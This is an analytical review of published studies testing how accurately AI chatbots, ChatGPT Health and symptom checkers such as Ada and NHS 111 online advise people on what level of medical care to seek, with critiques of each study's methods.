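The top score is less impressive than it looks, because always recommending a non-urgent doctor's visit would have been right 67% of the time, and o1-mini nearly always recommended one. It was right in 97% of runs on the non-emergency cases, but its total score implies that it recognised self-care cases in only 20 of 130 runs (15%).

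The model o4-mini-high did best on the self-care cases, at 48%, but it also recommended too little care 44 times. Since it recognised both emergencies every time, it must have recommended self-care to someone who needed a doctor in all 44 cases. That is about 15% of its runs on the non-emergency cases.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning was far more cautious. It made 217 errors in 450 runs (52% accuracy), but 216 of them were over-triage, meaning it advised more urgent care than the case needed. A user following its advice would have made many unnecessary trips but almost never stayed home wrongly. The Oxford trial's measure counts over-triage as an error, so this model would score worse on it than o1-mini.

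The study included only two emergencies, so it shows little about how often models miss them. GPT-5 missed one of the two in 5 of 40 runs across its versions with and without reasoning. No other model missed either emergency.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) includes a much larger set of emergencies, all psychiatric. The tests, run mainly in March 2026, used 112 vignettes divided equally among four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a message from a patient or relative that contained all the facts needed to judge its urgency.

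The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Each time, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 together made 14 of the 23 errors. The case that the most chatbots under-triaged, seven of the 15, was a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe unsupervised. In their written reasons, the chatbots gave more weight to what was absent, such as an active suicide plan, than to the person's inability to meet basic needs.

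This study also included GPT-4o, one of the Oxford models, which allows a direct comparison with its successors. GPT-4o chose the right level in 42.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 42.9%, and both recognised all 28 emergencies. Google's models improved far more, from 42.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 67.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the newer model missed one emergency and the older one missed none. Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 62.5% in version 4 to 57.1% in version 4.6. A later release may therefore be much better at triage, but it may also be about the same or worse.

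Some of the apparent errors reflect uncertainty about the right answer. When 50 clinicians rated the same cases, any two of them agreed on the level 63.1% of the time on average, only slightly more often than a chatbot agreed with a clinician (58.2%).

### The GPT-5.5 study

The most recent of these tests used the chatbots' ordinary websites. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Two-thirds of the questions came from public enquiries by patients, and an expert panel wrote the rest. Two respiratory doctors marked the answers on a five-level scale without knowing which model had written them.

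ChatGPT-5.5 matched the panel's level exactly in 77.3% of cases, Gemini in 70.7% and Grok in 63.3%. Counting other levels the panel had declared acceptable raised these figures to 88.7%, 82.0% and 75.3%. However, on the 50 questions describing an emergency, they recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases.

The 8% under-triage rate for emergencies may be somewhat too low, because the breakdown does not add up. Of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 answers to emergencies, 42 were acceptable and 4 were under-triaged, which leaves 4 unaccounted for. Those 4 cannot have been over-triaged, since the right answer was already the highest level. At most two of them can have lacked a clear recommendation, since only two of the model's 150 answers did.

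Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, in separate conversations about a week apart. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers would have led a patient to take the same action in 94.0% of cases, compared with 84.7% for Grok. ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted itself outright in one of 150 cases, and Grok in five. This is reassuring after GPT-4o gave two participants in the Oxford trial contradictory advice. However, those participants had described their headaches slightly differently, while Xiao and colleagues repeated the same words each time.

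| Study | Models tested | Cases | Levels of care | Correct level | Emergencies under-triaged | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and colleagues | 22 ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2 | 45 | 3 | 44%–74% | Only by GPT-5, in 5 of 40 runs | Mostly too urgent |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 4 | 42.0%–71.8% | 5.5% | 97% too urgent |
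| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 150 | 5 | 63.3%–77.3% | 8%–22%, depending on the model | Mixed |

The percentages cannot be compared between rows or with the Oxford models' scores, because the cases and scales differ. For example, ChatGPT-5.5 scored 77.3% on the respiratory questions and GPT-4o scored 64.7% in the Oxford trial, but many of the respiratory questions were routine requests for information. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they show no steady improvement. Published triage tests do not yet seem to cover general models released after July 2026.

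All three studies also leave out the back-and-forth with a user. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words, while the Oxford participant with gallstones typed about 110 characters. The chatbots in the psychiatric test were also told not to ask questions. In the respiratory study, a model that asked for more information never got it, and the doctors marked its first reply. The test could therefore penalise a model for asking questions, which is the right response to a vague message.

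The model that performs best with full information may not perform best with less. Ma (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.1 with DeepSeek V3.2 on low back pain. ChatGPT's reasoning was stronger with structured information, but DeepSeek made more accurate preliminary diagnoses from the patient's main complaint alone. DeepSeek also scored higher on triage from the same information, but that difference was not statistically significant.

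### Caution as an adjustable setting

A chatbot can recommend the wrong level of care because it cannot tell serious cases from mild ones, or because it can but sets its thresholds in the wrong place. Weilnhammer's results point largely to the thresholds, because the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency about equally well even though their accuracy varied widely.

The researchers then worked out a correction for each chatbot. For instance, if a chatbot usually recommended care within two days for cases that could wait a week, they would read its "two days" as "a week". They fitted these corrections using one set of messages, then applied them to the chatbots' answers to a second set, which a different model had written about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot recognised fewer emergencies than before. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that this does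 not show the corrections would work on new cases.

A cruder adjustment also helped the ChatGPT models. Taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case raised its accuracy by 4 points on average, while taking the most urgent lowered it by 6. But doing this in a real product would make the system less cautious, and its rare underestimates of urgency are the dangerous mistakes. A gain in average accuracy on a set with two emergencies is a weak reason to take that risk.

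Developers also have a motive for caution. Bean and colleagues point out that companies may prefer models that readily send people to a doctor or hospital, and they recommend watching for this so that health services are not overwhelmed. They found no significant sign of it among their participants in 2024. GPT-5.2's results suggest that the concern is more pressing now, at least for some models. However, the respiratory study found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged about as often as it over-triaged, and that the other two models under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also reported that OpenAI's health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, though the test is disputed.

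A cautious chatbot could be useful to the public even if its accuracy is mediocre. The Oxford participants tended to choose less urgent care than they needed, with or without a chatbot, so advice that errs towards more urgent care would move many of them closer to the right choice. This benefit would disappear if users learned to discount the advice. Someone whom a chatbot has twice sent to A&E with indigestion may well ignore it when a later pain is serious.

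### A Chinese trial with DeepSeek

The closest thing to a test of laypeople's decisions with later models is a trial in China led by Chenxi Liu. It ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025 and enrolled 6,360 adults, each of whom read one of 48 short vignettes. The trial is registered as Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

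Without help, participants first listed up to three possible causes and chose among seeking immediate care, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing a doctor within a week and managing at home. They then used the tool the researchers had randomly assigned them, either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine such as Baidu, Google or Bing, and answered the same questions again.

No results from the trial appear to have been published by early December 2026, 17 months after it ended. The delay doesn't indicate how the trial turned out, since the Oxford trial's results took almost 16 months to be published.

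| | Oxford trial | DeepSeek trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,298 in the UK | 6,360 in mainland China |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | DeepSeek V3 or R1 |
| Comparison group | Any source they would normally use | A search engine |
| Vignettes | 10, with deliberately unnecessary details | 48, short |
| Levels of care | 5 | 4 |
| Answers recorded | After using the source | Before and after |
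| Naming the illness | Any named condition on the doctors' list | Correct diagnosis among up to three |
| Very fast respondents | No minimum time reported | Excluded |

The Chinese design is stronger in several ways. If its two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them would be roughly 2.5 percentage points, less than half of Oxford's. The first answers would also show how often people switched from a wrong decision to a right one or from a right one to a wrong one. The Oxford researchers could not measure either kind of switch because they did not record what participants would have chosen without help.

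The team also tested both DeepSeek models, GPT-4o, o1 and 33 experienced doctors on the same vignettes. Once the results are out, readers should be able to compare laypeople, doctors and models.

The short vignettes are the Chinese study's main weakness as a check on the Oxford findings. Its layout closely matches that of an earlier American study, *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, which tested people before and after an internet search. Both used 48 vignettes, 12 for each of four levels of care, and each American vignette was under 50 words long. If the Chinese vignettes were similar, participants could type in a whole case in a sentence or two. They would hardly need to decide which facts mattered, a decision many Oxford participants got wrong.

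If DeepSeek users did no better than the search group, that would strongly support the Oxford findings, because the task had removed one of the main obstacles. A better result would show only that people can use good advice about a short, complete case, and they might still fail with a longer one.

Weak triage by DeepSeek itself could also limit how well its users do. In March 2025, researchers had already tested V3, R1 and six other models on a similar set of short vignettes. *LLMs near physician diagnosis but lag in triage* reports that the models came close to doctors on diagnosis but fell behind them on triage, the same pattern as in the Oxford models.

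### The exclusion of hasty respondents

The Chinese researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but they set the minimum at three minutes for the search engine group and six minutes for the DeepSeek group. A participant who took five minutes would therefore count only in the search engine group.

There may be a practical reason for this, since chatbots take time to answer, particularly a model like R1 that reasons at length first. Still, excluding people after they have been assigned to a group can undo the balance that randomisation creates. If the quick DeepSeek users were careless, removing them would make the chatbot look more helpful than it was. But they might instead have entered the short vignette, read the answer and accepted it, in which case removing them could understate the chatbot's benefit.

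The researchers also excluded anyone who gave an answer such as "don't know", whereas the Oxford trial counted participants as wrong if they finished without naming a relevant condition. Excluding these people raises accuracy in both groups, with a larger increase in the group where more people gave up. The entry does not give the number of people excluded for any of these reasons.

They first submitted the registration in November 2025, more than four months after the last participant finished, so it can't rule out that they chose outcomes or exclusions after seeing the data. Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan in advance, though they later added the tests of models alone.

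Asking for an answer first could also affect the result. People who have written down a diagnosis may be less likely to accept a different one from the chatbot than people who are undecided, so good advice would help them less. However, many real users also arrive with a guess.

### Other trials and repeats

Other randomised studies have given newer chatbots to members of the public but measured different things. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults a chatbot in the Google Health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others got one of two versions of an agent that followed a structured process.

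Clinicians rated the structured agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. Their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This supports the view that a chatbot's instructions matter as well as its underlying model. But every group had a chatbot, and nobody had to decide whether to see a doctor, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot helps people triage themselves.

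*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports on a month-long trial with actual patients that began on 2 June 2025 and involved 179 doctors. The researchers randomly assigned the patients of 117 doctors to have access to a medical chatbot or not, with about 5,800 completed visits in each group. The other 62 doctors saw only patients without access, which makes it possible to check whether the chatbot also changed how doctors treated patients who didn't have it.

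The outcomes were patients' use of health care and doctors' clinical practice, taken partly from medical records. Unlike vignettes, these outcomes show what people did, but they do not show whether it was the right decision. A patient who returns less often may have been well advised or wrongly reassured. Most participants had also already decided to see a doctor, whereas the Oxford study was about whether people should see one.

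Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* appeared in August 2026 but reanalyses the trial's conversations from 2024, so its results describe GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Two raters used an instrument designed for judging doctors to score how well the chatbots communicated in the longest conversations about two of the ten vignettes.

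Researchers could use the same transcripts for an inexpensive partial test. They could send the participants' opening messages to a 2026 model and count how often it recommended the right level of care or asked for the decisive fact. They could use only the opening messages, because participants wrote the later ones in response to the old models' replies. They would still need new participants to find out whether people acted on the better advice.

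## Dedicated health products

Besides using a better model, a company can improve on the chatbots in the Oxford trial by building a product for health questions and choosing how it collects the facts, what other information it has about the user and where it directs people afterwards. Most products open to the public are either symptom checkers, which use a series of questions to suggest possible causes and a level of care, or health modes of general chatbots, which keep the open conversation and add personal data.

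### What the products offer in late 2026

NHS 111 online, launched in 2017, is a symptom checker that follows fixed rules. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, put ten invented cases through it. Three needed no questions because the opening page lists chest pain, signs of a stroke and sudden confusion as reasons to call 999. The other seven took 8 to 22 questions.

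Such a questionnaire asks for the kind of facts that Oxford participants often left out. The drawbacks are the time it takes and the limited choice of answers. NHS 111 online can also refer people to a clinician, and in one of Brown's cases it recommended a call with an NHS nurse.

Ada, a symptom checker from Berlin, chooses its questions based on the user's earlier answers. Its results include a list of possible conditions with an estimate for each, such as "4 out of 100 people".

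OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Its main new feature was that users could connect their medical records and wellness apps, such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT could then explain a recent test result or help someone prepare for a doctor's appointment. After trying it with early testers, OpenAI began a wider release to adults in the US on 23 July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists both free and paid plans.

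OpenAI has also tuned the model behind ChatGPT for health. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in June, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Microsoft's Copilot Health and Amazon's Health AI are rival products. OpenAI's similarly named ChatGPT for Healthcare is for healthcare organisations, not the public.

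Access to medical records can fill some of the gaps in what users say, but not the ones that mattered most in the Oxford trial. A record may show that someone has diabetes or takes blood thinners, but it can't show that a headache began suddenly an hour ago or that a stomach pain is on the right side. For new symptoms, the product still depends on what the user types and the questions it asks.

OpenAI says it does not intend Health for diagnosis or treatment, and it tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately, but some will ask ChatGPT anyway. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January.

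### A trial of Ada and ChatGPT

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the symptom checker Ada with ordinary ChatGPT, not a health mode. They recruited 600 people in Germany through Prolific over three days in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 vignettes taken from messages people had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Participants then saw advice from Ada (301 people) or ChatGPT (299 people) and chose again. They earned an extra six cents if their final answer was correct.

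Participants didn't use either tool themselves. The researchers pasted each full vignette into ChatGPT and asked how urgent it was. Three people separately entered each vignette into Ada, and participants saw the majority result. The trial therefore tested what people do with advice based on complete information, but not whether laypeople answer Ada's questions well, which are the main thing a symptom checker adds.

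The paper does not name the ChatGPT version. In March 2024 it would have been GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both older than the three models in the Oxford trial.

| Right answer | Ada: correct before | Ada: correct after | ChatGPT: correct before | ChatGPT: correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
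| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Overall accuracy rose by 11.3 points with Ada (P < 0.001) and did not change significantly with ChatGPT (P = 0.79). The difference between the tools was also significant, but nearly all of Ada's advantage came from mild cases. The percentages imply that Ada's users gave 34 more correct answers after the advice than before, 29 of them for self-care cases. ChatGPT's users gave eight more correct answers for the more serious cases and ten fewer for self-care, so these almost cancelled out.

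Ada thus helped people mainly by telling them they could stay at home. That would prevent unnecessary appointments, but the trial doesn't show that Ada made anyone safer. Both groups recognised more emergencies after the advice, and ChatGPT's users recognised slightly more than Ada's. Neither improvement was statistically significant, since only about 22 people in each group had an emergency to judge.

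ChatGPT's weakness with mild cases is consistent with the results for OpenAI's later models, several of which advised almost everyone to see a doctor. People who already tend towards caution learn little from advice that is even more cautious. Among the participants who changed their answer after seeing ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. With Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less urgent care.

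### How often users corrected a wrong decision

Kopka and colleagues also report how often people accepted correct advice. In the Ada group, 170 people were wrong at first and then received correct advice, and 63 of them (37%) switched to the right answer. For ChatGPT, the paper reports 57%, but its counts (38 of 52) work out to 73%.

These counts conflict with the trial's other results. If 53.2% of the 301 people in the Ada group were right at first, only 141 were wrong, so 170 people with wrong answers cannot have received correct advice. The number who switched is also too high, because only 80 people in the Ada group changed their answer and the number of correct answers rose by 34. At most 57 people can therefore have gone from wrong to right, with 23 going from right to wrong.

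The trial's more basic figures still allow a rough estimate. Of the 141 people who were wrong at first, between 34 and 57 (24% to 40%) corrected themselves after seeing Ada's advice. In the ChatGPT group, at most 24 of 135 (18%) did. Ada's users therefore corrected more of their mistakes, but these figures don't measure uptake, because some of these people received wrong advice. ChatGPT may have given fewer people correct advice.

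Interviews with 24 other people, who thought aloud while using the tools, offer some clues about how the presentation of answers may affect users. One found ChatGPT's answer too generic, like something "you would write in a guide". Another had been fairly sure the problem wasn't urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. People who felt overwhelmed or received conflicting information tended to choose more urgent care. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, so their comments are more useful as explanations to test than as evidence of how common these reactions are.

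This trial is the best evidence that the Oxford result might not apply to dedicated products. A symptom checker improved laypeople's choice of care, and the Oxford trial would probably have detected an improvement that large. But the German participants did not face the difficulty of describing a case, and the trial had no group using a search engine or a health service's website. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31.

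### How much symptom checkers differ

The researchers chose Ada because it had been among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so its result can't represent the whole category. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well symptom checkers, LLMs and laypeople chose the right level of care. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers, 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

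The weakest symptom checkers are right less often than laypeople, so following their advice could make people's decisions worse. Choosing a good one is hard because the same product scores very differently from one study to the next. Symptomate's results, for example, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8%. Doctorlink had the highest score, 90.0%, but only one study tested it. Among products tested more than once, Healthy Children averaged 68.8% and NHS 111 online 66.1%. The studies used different cases, and most had one person enter all the symptoms. Some developers sponsored tests of their own products. The reviewers found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because the cases were invented and clearer than real ones.

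The averages by urgency are more informative than the overall scores:

| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

LLMs rarely told anyone to stay at home, the same weakness they had in the German trial. Symptom checkers gave this advice somewhat more reliably than laypeople. But these figures combine different sets of studies, and the LLMs were early ones, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

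In September 2025, Brown compared NHS 111 online with two newer chatbots, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three were right about whether the patient needed an emergency department in nine of ten cases. NHS 111 online wrongly recommended a call from a nurse for acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, while both chatbots unnecessarily recommended hospital for a kidney infection.

The two chatbots asked only one follow-up question between them across the ten cases. They had little need to ask more because Brown, a doctor, had written the vignettes and included the important facts. The test was also very small, with one attempt per case and one person judging the results. It showed no sign that the longer questionnaire led to better decisions when the information was complete, but a questionnaire is most useful when the user would otherwise leave something out.

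### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its release. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues report that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

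The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs. For each of these 60 vignettes, they varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 responses in total. Three doctors had set the right level of care for each vignette, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Half of the vignettes had two acceptable levels.

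The 52% comes from a small part of this material. Only four vignettes had the emergency department as the single right answer, and they described just two illnesses:

- Acute asthma: ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 responses.
- Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes: it under-triaged 5 of 32.

ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses for the first two illnesses. After one of the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses for these four. Across all six illnesses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

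Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product would miss an emergency in real life, since both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. The 960 responses also contain less information than 960 independent ones would. As the same reviewer pointed out in the published peer review, changing details such as race hardly affected the output, so the 16 versions of a vignette were nearly repeats.

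The asthma result is still worrying. In the version with measurements, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and tests suggested the lungs were beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

It also recommended more care than necessary. When the right answer was to monitor the problem at home, it recommended a doctor in 65% of responses. The study's tables show that it recommended the emergency room in 35 of the 160 responses where a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours was the single right answer, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent no one there without an emergency.

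In the mild cases, ChatGPT Health correctly recommended staying at home in 65.6% of responses when the vignette included measurements and in 4.7% when it did not. This gives some support to connecting medical records, which could supply reassuring test results. However, the vignettes also contained fresh vital signs and examination findings that a person at home may not have. In the two main emergencies, under-triage was slightly higher with measurements than without.

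The researchers also found that a banner with a crisis line appeared in 41 of 224 responses to a patient who described suicidal thoughts. Nadkarni said in the hospital's press release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The tables show inconsistency more clearly than inversion, but inconsistency is also a serious fault in a safety feature. The banner appeared in 17% of responses to the three scenarios in which the patient had identified a method and in 20% of responses to the other four. In one scenario it appeared every time, but when the researchers added normal test results, it never appeared.

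### The dispute over the answer format

The study's prompt prevented ChatGPT Health from answering as it normally would. It had to use only the information in the message, keep its explanation under 150 words, choose one of four letters and give a confidence score. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, David Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University argue that an exam-style format can create errors. They first tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 scenarios they had written. Accuracy was 63.6% with that format and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them.

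In the asthma case, the answer format made a large difference for three models. When they had to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right in both formats.

The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, and the overall advantage of natural messages disappeared:

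| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct over all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the patient's wording, under-triage more than doubled when the models answered in free text instead of choosing a letter. The scoring explains part of the increase. The four-level scale has no category for "today" between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. The models often told the patient to get seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. Two language models acting as judges had to fit that advice into one category, and they put every answer scored as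 under-triage in the 24-to-48-hour one.

The 50% figure overstates the danger, because advice to see someone today is very different from advice to wait a day or two. But conditional advice carries a risk too, since the patient must check the condition and act on it.

The format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 attempts using the original prompt. Given the same case and format, ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 responses across different patient details. The other 13 responses account for more than a third of the 33 misses behind the headline figure. The other asthma vignette, with symptoms only, was hard for every model in every format. A doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that asthma patients like these necessarily needed the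 emergency department.

One possible reason for the difference is the underlying model. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than most of those in the Australian test. But on all 60 vignettes without the added variations, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, almost as high as the six newer models' 81.8%, so its weakness may have been specific to asthma.

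Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. They used the basic version of each vignette, not all 16 variants, and one doctor checked the rewritten messages. They collected a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They dropped an earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage because the test on the original vignettes did not support it.

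In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers put an instruction before each patient's message, telling the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious the problem might be and how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the highest scores in the paper. They ran this experiment only once, but it suggests that a company could noticeably improve triage by changing a health mode's standing instructions, without a new model.

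### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI objected to the Mount Sinai study on much the same grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically go and was a "misleading reflection" of its real performance. According to Digital Health Insights, the company said it had designed the product for conversations in which users add context when asked follow-up questions.

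The Mount Sinai researchers replied that their vignettes were clear and complete, so the product was unlikely to perform better with real users. That argument holds if real users differ only in leaving things out. It is weaker if the product makes up for the omissions by asking good questions, which the researchers' prompt prevented. OpenAI's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the product asks such questions and that people answer them. A trial with laypeople could settle this, but neither the Mount Sinai study nor the Australian one included lay users.

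OpenAI has since published its own evaluations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant outscored both GPT-4o and physician-written answers in all five of the company's categories. It also reports that the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71% in two months. These results are evidence of better answers, but they don't show what users decided after reading them.

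Mount Sinai planned to test updated versions, but no independent retest of ChatGPT Health seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest substitute is Xiao and colleagues' July study of questions about breathing and lung disease. In that study, ordinary ChatGPT-5.5 answered freely and under-triaged 8% of emergencies. The lower rate is encouraging, since asthma cases accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's errors in January. But the July study used different cases and scoring, and it did not test the health mode.

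### Specialised tools for clinicians

Tools built for medicine do not necessarily have more medical knowledge than general models. The clearest evidence is *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper that compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with leading models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

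The general models did better than the specialised tools in all three parts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. On 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4% and GPT 94.2%, while the specialised tools scored about 89%. The general models also did better on 500 tasks that tested agreement with physicians' judgement. On 100 questions from clinicians' routine work, physicians rated the general models' answers as more accurate, more complete and clearer.

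The oncologist Ido Wolf, who wrote the article, reported a similar experience in cancer care, where restricting models to chosen literature and guidelines did not necessarily improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. His experience suggests that limiting a health product to medical sources does not guarantee greater accuracy.

However, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI serve clinicians, who can ask a precise question and judge the answer. Their weaker performance has little bearing on Ada or NHS 111 online, which help the public mainly by asking users questions.

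## Role-played scenarios and real illness

Most tests so far, of both general chatbots and health products, have used written cases. The Oxford participants received a small fee to imagine having a headache or stomach pain, and their decisions did not affect their own health. People who are actually ill might do better or worse with a chatbot than these participants did.

### How a patient differs from a reader

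Someone with gallstones can tell a chatbot whether the pain spreads to their shoulder. A volunteer playing that patient has only the vignette, and if it doesn't mention the shoulder, they have to guess or say they don't know. Vignettes may therefore understate the value of a chatbot that asks good questions. A volunteer on a flat fee also earns nothing extra by sending another message, while a person in pain has a reason to continue the conversation.

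Whoever writes a vignette has already noticed the symptoms, put them in order and left out most of what else the person felt that day. Real patients have to do this themselves. They do not necessarily mention every relevant symptom at the start, and they add distracting details (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Fear may also lead them to play down a symptom or focus on the wrong one.

*Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation* reports some of these difficulties among Swedish patients who had to complete an automated symptom checker before contacting their health centre. In interviews, many said they found it hard to answer accurately. One felt unable to answer the follow-up questions and worried about the consequences of getting them wrong. Another wondered how much to write "to be taken seriously". A volunteer reading a vignette does not have these worries.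 Someone asking ChatGPT also worries less than these patients, because ChatGPT does not control access to a clinic.

### What the Oxford omissions can show

To describe a symptom, a person has to notice it, decide that it matters and put it into words. The Oxford participants had the symptoms in writing, so they mainly had to decide what to pass on. Their omissions show that people given a full description often pass on only part of it, but are weak evidence that people cannot describe their own symptoms.

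Whether real patients would leave out as much depends on why the participants did. If the participants didn't know which facts mattered, patients will have the same problem, and may also fail to notice some symptoms. If the participants were hurrying, or if reading about a pain made less impression than feeling one would, patients may well say more. Someone who has just had the worst headache of their life is unlikely to forget that it came on suddenly, but could more easily forget a change in diet.

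In the Würzburg experiment, people wrote less about their symptoms for a chatbot than for a doctor. According to SciTechDaily, what they wrote for the chatbot was also less useful for judging urgency, and the same trend appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time. People are therefore probably not brief with chatbots just because they are pretending to be ill. This evidence is limited, though, because the participants were answering a survey rather than seeking help, and no chatbot replied to ask for more.

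### Google's clinic study

Researchers had previously tested AMIE, Google's interviewing system, mainly on actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE took histories from patients of a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient had an urgent care appointment within the next five days. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers then sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

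Of the 100 patients who completed the conversation, 98 went on to their appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians read those patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim about users, since these patients evidently gave AMIE enough information. The SymptomAI study, whose users also had real symptoms, is further evidence against it. In both studies, the chatbot interviewed users, which the Oxford chatbots often failed to do.

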